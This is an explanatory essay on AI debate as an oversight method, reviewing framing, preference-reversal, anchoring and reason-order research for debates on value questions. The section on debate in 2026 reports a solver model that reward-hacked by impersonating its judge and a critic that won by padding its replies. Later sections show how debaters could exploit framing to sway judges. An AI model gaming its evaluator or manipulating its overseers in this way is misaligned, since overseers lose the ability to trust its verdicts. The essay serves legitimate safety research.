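# Constructed preferences and framing effects in AI debate on value questions

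## How AI debate works and what it means for a preference to be constructed

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers can then train the systems on the verdict. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument.

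Most experiments on debate use questions with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem or a detective story with a solution. People also ask AI systems value questions, from where to go on holiday to how much a town should pay for cleaner air. The answers depend on what matters and how much, even when everyone agrees on the relevant facts. Behavioral decision research, the field that studies how people actually choose, has long found that people often have no settled preference before they are asked for one. They form one on the spot, and the result is affected by the order of the options, the point of comparison and the wording of the question, much of which a debater supplies.

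### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version of the game, with two agents whom they called Alice and Bob:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
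5. One agent's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. Training uses self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which one model repeatedly plays both sides and shifts toward whatever wins. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 2, because an agent that expects a challenge has reason to open with the answer it can best defend.

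Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, both agents should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could gain by switching to a lie. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer might differ between settings. They supported it with a toy experiment on handwritten digits and an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder questions by refereeing a debate than by working alone.

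Debates can stay short because they follow a single line of argument. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show anyone. But if Alice had a branch more likely to persuade this particular judge, she would have taken it. One well-argued exchange is therefore evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves.

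### Alaska or Bali

The running example in the 2018 paper is a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty does not end the debate, because the traveler might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

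After the opening answers, every move in this exchange is factual. The passport office can confirm how long a passport takes, whatever the judge's tastes. The debaters never discuss what the traveler wants from a holiday. Irving and colleagues' example depends on the judge being able to rank pairs of destinations. If the judge can, two rounds of perfect play find the best destination.

A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) returned to the same holiday example, and one of its versions of the debate goes differently. The Alaska side objects that Bali is far too hot. The Bali side answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska side replies that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but loses when the Bali side points out that it is January.

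A calendar can settle the last move. The claim about heat and cold is a value move, a statement about what the judge wants or how much one consideration should weigh against another, and nothing similar can settle it. The judge can think back to past holidays but ultimately has to decide whether the statement seems true. The larger tree of arguments that Irving and Askell drew includes other value moves, such as the claims that the traveler hates jet lag or that some drawback is insignificant compared with the length of the trip. Other moves mix facts and values. Calling Bali too hot combines a temperature with a standard for what counts as too hot, and Irving and Askell wrote that model builders cannot cleanly separate the two.

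Askell gave a purer case in a 2018 talk at a London conference. One agent recommends a red road bike and the other a blue fixie, a bike with a single fixed gear. The first agent says that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. Askell asked the audience to suppose that she cares so much about hills that she would happily pay $100 more for the bike that handles them. The other agent then has no true reply that could win, and should concede.

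The example depends on the supposition it starts with. Suppose instead that she has never thought about what the hills are worth to her. Then the remark about hills may itself make them decisive, and the other agent can now reply by talking about the $100.

The rules leave some room for a judge who cannot rank the options. Alice may argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob must then name an advantage of Bali that the judge does not see as offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. This helps a judge who notices that they have no ranking, but it does little for one who forms a ranking during the debate and believes they had it all along.

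### Debate in 2026

In reward hacking, a model in training exploits errors in whatever scores it, so its score rises while its work gets worse. The first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking came from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the comparison condition, a solver wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate condition, a critic, which was the same model under a different prompt, also argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of votes it received, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure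 results.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell, even as its reward kept climbing. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's votes tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only about two percentage points higher than without a critic (74.7% against 72.6%), but the increase closed 45% of the gap to a model trained directly on the answer key, which reached 77.3%.

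The benefit depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies until it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned the same nitpicking as one told to attack, because nitpicking earned more reward either way.

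The researchers could see all this because the mathematics problems had known correct answers. They measured hacking as a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and those answers, and they warned that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently. Value questions usually have no known correct answer, so if a debater wins by changing what the judge wants, the record may look just as it would if the debater had won by informing the judge.

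Results with human judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it.

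### Constructed preferences

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used a baseball joke to lay out three views of values. Three umpires explain how they call pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the first view, a value exists the way a body temperature does, and people report it as best they can, possibly with some bias. On the second, people know their preferences directly, the way they know the multiplication table. On the third, people construct their preferences in the course of answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the research they had reviewed fitted the third view best.

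A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked for it, rather than retrieving it from a stored ranking. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) contrasted this idea with the classical picture in economics, where a decision maker has a complete ranking of all the options and picks the highest-ranked one.

A stored ranking would have to pass two tests. The first, description invariance, requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options yield the same preference. A traveler who hears that one Bali trip in ten loses a day to rain should like Bali as much as one who hears that nine in ten lose none. The second, procedure invariance, requires that equivalent ways of asking, such as choosing between two options and putting a price on each, yield the same ranking. Slovic compares this with weighing. A pan balance shows which of two objects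 is heavier, a sliding scale weighs them one at a time, and both put the objects in the same order. Choosing is like the pan balance and pricing is like the sliding scale, but when researchers measure preferences, the two often produce different rankings.

According to Slovic, a sizable body of research shows that neither requirement holds. This is worse for the classical picture than ordinary measurement error, which assumes there is a true value to measure. When people give opposite answers to two equivalent questions, it is unclear which answer is their preference, or whether either is. Slovic was careful not to call choosing the true measure and pricing the distorted one.

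He applied the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environments. Many everyday choices don't fit that description. Someone who orders the same coffee every morning is presumably retrieving an existing preference. But most value questions worth staging an AI debate about will be important and complex, and many will be unfamiliar.

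Slovic also described how people build a preference when they have none to retrieve. They rely on the most prominent attribute, ignore shared features or differences that seem inessential, or bring in a new attribute that favors one option. Some rearrange the problem until one option seems better on every count, which spares them a painful trade-off. A debater can do any of this for the judge. A person stuck on a hard choice is looking for a reason to settle it, and debaters supply reasons. A constructed preference can still have value, and Slovic allowed that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people had derived them thoughtfully.

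### What the proposers said about values

Irving and colleagues themselves raised doubts in 2018 about debate on moral questions. They had tried an informal game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. They granted that a reader could accept this result and remain skeptical about complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. One test they suggested was to see how adding steps of debate changes bias in a domain where people's unaided answers are prone to it. They also wrote that debate is not working if every new statement, even at the end, swings the judge to the other side.

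Irving and Askell described debate as amplifying the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts. A judge who is happy to have the bias confirmed would reward debaters for feeding it, and the best debaters might then be quite malicious. Irving and Askell guessed that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails below it, but they called this only an intuition and said the threshold could differ widely between questions.

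These worries assume that there is a right answer, which the judge can miss because of a mistaken moral sentiment or a bias. They fit the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them and sometimes sees badly. Irving and Askell did look beyond this picture. They wanted the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding their biases, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They conceded that it is unclear whether this state is well defined for actual people.

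Economists had met the same difficulty long before, when they tried to put prices on nature. Their surveys ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean the air, and few people have such a figure in mind. Slovic recounts that he and two colleagues argued in 1993 that the designers of these surveys should work like architects, who build a value that people can defend, rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. A survey designer can at least try to be neutral about which value comes out, whereas a debater is rewarded for one particular verdict. If a judge picks Bali after hearing claims about passports and about the judge's own taste for heat, it is unclear whether the judge already preferred Bali or whether the debate created that preference.

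## How wording and reference points change a choice

The best-known failure of description invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States faces an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a program with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

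| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Chose the certain program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving no one | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people leaves 400 dead, so both groups chose between the same two programs. Either choice is reasonable, because both programs save 200 people on average and some people value certainty more than others do. But a preference between the programs should not depend on whether they are described in terms of lives saved or deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

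### Why the preference reverses

Their explanation was prospect theory, which holds that people choosing under risk value gains and losses from a reference point, rather than final outcomes as in standard economic theory. The word "saved" leads people to count from 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" leads them to count from no deaths, so each death is a loss.

Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the value function with the median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

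- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88

The exponent is below 1, so both curves flatten with distance from zero, and the first 200 lives add more value than the last 200. A program's score is the value of each outcome times its probability, added up. (The full theory replaces the probabilities with decision weights, which this calculation omits.)

| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Winner |
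|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Certain program |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −417.7 | Gamble |

The gamble offers three times as many survivors at a third of the probability, but on this curve saving 600 lives feels only about 2.6 times as good as saving 200, so people prefer the sure option. With deaths, the flattening favors the gamble. Six hundred deaths are 50% more than 400 but feel only about 43% worse, so people would rather risk 600 deaths than accept 400 for certain.

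The multiplier of 2.25 does not cause the reversal. It applies to both programs in the deaths version, and without it the gamble would still have the higher value, at −185.6 compared with −194.9 for the certain option. Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives the same result.

Nobody can say which of the two answers to the disease problem is the mistake, but in another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, one answer is plainly worse. They asked 150 people to make two choices together: between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. As the same curve predicts, most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman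 showed the combined figures to a new group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

### Loss aversion and the status quo

The 2.25 in the formula stands for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Kühberger cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, in which more than 600 estimates of loss aversion averaged 1.955. Losses therefore count for about twice as much as gains. Loss aversion matters when a single option could bring either a gain or a loss. Under the formula, a coin toss that could cost $100 becomes attractive only when the possible win exceeds about $250.

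The position of the reference point therefore matters. Tversky and Kahneman described a racegoer who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If the racegoer counts from the present, the bet could win $140 or lose $10. If the racegoer counts from the start of the day, it could bring them back to even or increase their loss from $140 to $150. With the value function above, a bettor who counts from the present needs about an 18% chance of winning before the bet looks attractive, while one who counts from the start of the day needs only about 6%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that bets on long shots are most popular on the last race.

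The reference point is whatever outcome feels neutral. Often that is the status quo, because people have adapted to it and will keep it if they do nothing. Habit can set a reference point without any words. In an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik that Kühberger describes, starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven. They then chose between a reliable four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Much like people, the birds were more willing to take the risk when they had learned to expect seven, which made four a disappointment.

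When the status quo is the reference point, loss aversion favors leaving things as they are. If a town is deciding whether to pay a tax for cleaner air, residents see the tax as a loss and the cleaner air as a gain, so they give the tax about double weight. If the town already had both the tax and the cleaner air, residents would see the dirtier air as the loss in a proposal to abolish both. The two options are the same in each case, but residents would tend to favor whichever one they already had.

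### How large the effect is

Later studies confirm that wording affects choices, but the effect is about half the size of the original 50-point gap. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Kühberger combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018, corrected for journals' tendency to publish only significant results, and got 0.52.

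The Many Labs project avoided that problem by counting every participating laboratory's result, and estimated an effect of 0.60. In 2022, Im and Chen reported 0.61, on a similar scale, from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. Kühberger equates an effect of 0.60 with a rise in support for an option from 36% to 64%.

In a 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues, more than 40 studies used problems closely modeled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people in these studies chose the certain option when its wording described a gain and 41% when it described a loss, a difference of 22 points. In *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the particular story. They varied the stakes (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout. According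 to Kühberger, the effect appeared in almost every variation and averaged about 26 points.

The framing effect disappeared in a 2001 study by Druckman, cited by Kühberger, when participants read that the certain program would save 200 people and 400 would die. The original wording gives only one of these numbers for the certain program, but it states both possible results of the gamble. Kühberger's own experiments had similar results. The effect also disappeared when the statement that the gamble might save no one was removed.

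The value function does not explain this easily, because the outcomes are the same with or without the extra words. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, people reduce the numbers to a rough gist. "Some people are saved" sounds better than "some are saved or none are", and "some people die" sounds worse than "some die or nobody dies". Other researchers argue that a speaker's choice of words carries information, which would make some framing effects reasonable. Huizenga and colleagues compared four formal models in 2023 and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture of them. The effect is therefore better established than its explanation, and the numbers from the value function are best read as illustrating one way it could arise.

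Some wording effects don't depend on a gamble. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* includes a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains. *Ok Google*, a paper on running experiments through voice assistants, describes a shopping problem in which another branch of a store sells an item for $5 less. When the item was cheap, 68% would make the trip, compared with 29% when it was expensive. The Many Labs 2 project replicated this result.

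Some other kinds of wording make little difference. People who design health campaigns often choose between stressing the benefits of acting and the harms of not acting, and Kühberger reports very small and mostly insignificant differences between the two. In a meta-analysis of food studies, positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (*d* = 0.82) but almost none on intentions (*d* = 0.05).

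### Moral judgments

The disease problem is already partly moral, since other people's lives are at stake. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) tested the effect of wording in dilemmas where one set of people or another must die. Half of the participants read versions with the word "kill" and half read versions with "save". The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced their answers. *Moral judgment reloaded* reports that people lean toward inaction when a question uses "kill" and toward action when it uses "save", so its test dilemmas leave both words out of the final question.

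Even the usual wording of the trolley problem is one-sided. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a switch would send it down a side track, where it would kill one person. Researchers commonly ask whether it is appropriate to hit the switch to avoid the five deaths. *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* points out that they don't also describe not hitting the switch as saving the one at the expense of the five.

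People trained in philosophy are also subject to these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. In the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths, and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

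Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to weigh arguments on both sides and consider other ways of describing the case. They took almost twice as long to answer as the other participants, but the wording affected them just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no sign of smaller effects among philosophers who knew about framing effects, claimed expertise in them or said they already had a stable opinion, though these groups were smaller and the comparisons less precise. A debate judge's claim to have a settled view may therefore be weak evidence that they have one.

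The widest survey of moral cases, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.50 when different people saw the positive and negative wordings. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced it to 0.22, which is a shift of about 11 points on Kühberger's conversion. That result is hard to reconcile with Steiger and Kühberger's correction, which left a medium-sized effect. The higher figure is more credible for the disease problem itself, because the Many Labs estimate of 0.60 involved no selection by journals. There is little evidence on other moral questions, since more than four-fifths of the results that McDonald and colleagues pooled came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

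### How many people change their answer

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) argued that framing effects are less damaging than they look. If 90% of people call an action right under one frame and 20% do under another, then 70 in every 100 would have answered differently under the other frame. Demaree-Cotton applied this calculation to the published moral studies that reported usable figures. Where a frame made a significant difference, on average about 80% of people would have given the same answer under either frame.

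But that average is weak evidence about the effect of "kill" and "save", because nearly all of the results behind it concern the order of the cases, and the rest mostly compare a story about "you" with one about a named stranger. Demaree-Cotton left out both the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's study because people in them chose what to do rather than giving a moral verdict. She also observed that questions about preferences and decisions seem to produce larger effects. In many debates on value questions, the judge would have to make this kind of choice.

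McDonald and colleagues object to the calculation because a gap between two groups shows only the net change. If a new wording moves 30 people in 100 toward an option and 10 away from it, the gap is 20 points, but 40 people have changed their answer. The 22-point average for disease-like problems is therefore the smallest share of people who could have switched. To find the actual share, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

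If a debater uses the same wording on every judge, its advantage depends on the net change in choices. On the averages above, a debater defending the certain option would win 63% of the time with one wording and 41% with the other, if nobody replied. A debater that knew how a particular judge reacts to wording could do better, because it could also exploit judges whose choices shift in the opposite direction from the average.

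Demaree-Cotton noted that an answer the frame favors is more likely than average to depend on the frame. When the options are worded as gains, 63 of every 100 people choose the certain gain. If the wording shifts no one in the opposite direction, 22 of those 63, or about 35%, would have chosen the gamble under the other wording. In the original 1981 data, the share is 50 out of 72, or 69%.

Demaree-Cotton cites evidence that framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, such as views on abortion, and expects the same for everyday moral questions with clear answers. But *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that wording may change how strongly a person holds an answer even when the answer stays the same. A weakened conviction could be easier for the next argument to overturn.

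Demaree-Cotton also worried that people outside the laboratory may encounter several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of deciding the answer, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. She knew of no study that had tested how frames combine. A debate could easily contain more than three.

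## How order, anchors and the way of asking change a choice

Even if both debaters described every option in the same neutral words, the judge would still have to pick a winner rather than name a price, would compare the two answers side by side, and would hear some figures and arguments before others. Psychologists have found that each of these features can change what people prefer.

### Choosing and pricing

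The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets with roughly equal average payoffs. Each pair had a safe bet, with a good chance of a small prize, and a big-prize bet with worse odds. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the big-prize bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

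Students often put a higher price on the bet they had turned down, so choosing and pricing did not measure the same preference. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the big-prize bet. After choosing the big-prize bet, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random mistakes could not produce this asymmetry. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

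This happens because each way of asking gives extra weight to a different feature of the bet. A person who has to name a price starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. The size of the prizes affected only the prices the students named, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

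In a third experiment, participants played bets for points that converted to money. One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic had chosen the safe bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the big-prize bet and 400 for the safe one. Someone could sell him the big-prize bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400 and start again, gaining 150 points each time. The experimenters interviewed 11 participants about their reversals and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how such a trade would lose them points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

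Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals as applied to economics. They dealt with thirteen possible flaws, including weak incentives and the chance that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes, or put the money on a desk in front of the participants, and got much the same result. In the 1990s two teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are absent when someone judges a single debate about a value question.

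A debate ends in a choice, so it matters which features people overweight when they choose. In a problem that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a highway safety program that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives but cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the program that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they work out an exact trade-off. Choosing by that attribute is easier to do and easier to justify to oneself and others.

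The same thing happens with environmental goods. When people compared better air quality with an upgraded computer, 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. A debate about whether a town should pay for cleaner air could therefore favor clean air more than a debate about how much the town should pay, even if the same residents judged both.

### Seeing the options together

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the question the same and varied only whether people saw one option or two. He asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller one offered more. This second difference was not statistically significant by itself, but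 the reversal between the two conditions was.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 10,000, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, collected many results of this kind. In two of them, students said what salary they would pay a programmer and what they would pay for a CD player:

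| Option | Average offer when seen together | Average offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with 0.003% distortion, holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with 0.01% distortion, holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |

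Hsee removed the reversal for the CD players by telling people that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Students who saw only one player then offered $222 if it had the better sound and $177 if it had the worse. Lowenthal found a similar reversal in voting, in a study that Hsee and colleagues describe. People comparing two candidates voted for the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction, while people who rated the candidates separately preferred the one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record.

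In a debate, judges see both answers, so they can use figures that would mean little alone. But comparison can also make a difference look more important than it will feel later. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that people who compare options overestimate how much happier the better one would make them. A 2021 replication by Anvari and colleagues had mixed results but found the effect for differences in quantity, such as selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80. A traveler choosing between Alaska and Bali compares the two beforehand but will experience only one. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of evaluating options, together or separately, is reliable, and notes that the experiments do not settle the question.

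The effect of seeing an option alone has replicated better than the effect of comparison. In 1998 Hsee found that people can value a smaller serving of ice cream that overfills a small cup more highly than a larger serving that leaves a big cup partly empty, but only when they see one serving at a time. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three studies from Hsee's paper. The replication had 403 participants, according to a conference summary, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). The less-is-better effect appeared in all three studies, with sizes from *d* = 0.32 to 0.99. Support was weaker for the more obvious claim that people prefer *more* when they see both options.

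Hsee's work also suggests another possible cause of the reversals in the gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose between two bets but priced them one at a time, so their preferences may have reversed because they compared the bets only when choosing, rather than because they were asked for a price. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated these two possible causes. People preferred the riskier gambles when they evaluated them separately and the less risky ones when they evaluated them jointly, whether they were choosing or pricing. One of the 1971 students had similarly explained that the big-prize bet's value changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

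Comparison probably doesn't explain all of the reversals, though. Slovic reports that they fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like restaurant dinners instead of money. We would expect this drop if asking for a price draws extra attention to amounts of money.

### Anchors

When a value question asks for an amount, an irrelevant number can affect the answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products based on their answers.

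Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Depending on the product, students with above-median digits offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not what either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first price is largely arbitrary and the later ones are sensible in relation to it. Anyone who saw only the later prices could easily conclude that the students had firm preferences.

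Unfamiliarity with the product does not explain the effect. In another experiment, people listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another group considered the same question for 50 cents. The first group then demanded an average of 40 cents per sound, and the second demanded 60 cents. The gap did not narrow over nine rounds. When people bid against each other in small groups, their bids converged within each group, but bids in groups that started with a high anchor stayed well above those in groups that started with a low one.

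Ariely and colleagues also tested several anchors in a row, which is closer to a debate where each side mentions different figures. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, each for a different unpleasant sound, and another group considered the same amounts in reverse. By the third sound, both groups had seen all three figures, but the first anchor still affected their demands more than the most recent one. Those who began with 10 cents demanded 45 cents on average, and those who began with 90 demanded 63.

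A debater may gain less from naming the first figure than this experiment suggests. Ariely and colleagues think the effect lasts because people try to stay consistent with their own first answer, and everyone in the experiment had stated a price before seeing the next anchor. A judge who stays silent until the end of a debate has no earlier answer to be consistent with.

Anchors also seem to affect prices more than rankings. In one of the sound experiments, people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and their anchors had no detectable effect on the ranking. Anchoring is therefore a bigger concern when a town decides how much to spend on cleaner air than when a traveler chooses between Alaska and Bali.

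Two later studies found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same method and found very weak anchoring for ordinary products and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with unpleasant sounds and got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2024), in *It's education, not gender*, found anchoring when people said what wage they would want for a task, with larger effects among those with less education and less work experience. The keyboard prices come from only about 11 students in each fifth of the sample, and they are a poor guide to how far an anchor would move a typical judge.

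### The order of reasons

Slovic suggests a link between these findings: different frames and ways of asking bring different reasons to mind. Query theory is a more specific version of this idea. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) proposed it in *Aspects of Endowment*, and it breaks the construction of a preference into steps:

1. A person facing a decision silently looks for reasons, first for one option and then for the other.
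2. The situation affects which option the person starts with.
3. Recalling reasons for the first option makes reasons for the second harder to recall, much as naming some items on a list can block memory of the rest.
4. The person decides on the basis of the reasons that came to mind, and these tend to favor the option they started with.

Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect. People who own a coffee mug typically want at least twice as much money to give it up as non-owners would accept instead of the mug. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since only the owners would lose a mug. Johnson and colleagues found that owners tended to think first about the merits of the mug, while non-owners tended to think first about those of the money. When participants had to consider these reasons in the opposite order, the endowment effect disappeared. Changing the order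 could also create a similar gap among people who did not own a mug.

Weber and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people choosing between gift certificates were less patient when they considered delaying one than when they considered bringing a later one forward, even if the amounts and dates were the same. The difference disappeared when people listed their reasons in the reverse of their natural order.

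The theory may also explain part of the framing effect in the disease problem. Wall and colleagues (2020), in *Risky Choice Frames Shift the Structure and Emotional Valence of Internal Arguments*, asked people to list their thoughts as they decided. Those who read about lives saved listed arguments for the certain program earlier and more often. When the researchers influenced which arguments people listed first, the wording had less effect.

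Debaters supply reasons in sequence, so they could influence the third step directly. Suppose the first speaker gives four reasons for going to Bali before the traveler has thought of any for Alaska. If reading reasons interferes with memory the way recalling them does, the traveler will then come up with fewer reasons for Alaska. The opponent can make up for this by listing Alaska's merits, but may not know about reasons that only the traveler could supply, such as a childhood wish to see a glacier, and those are the most likely to be left out.

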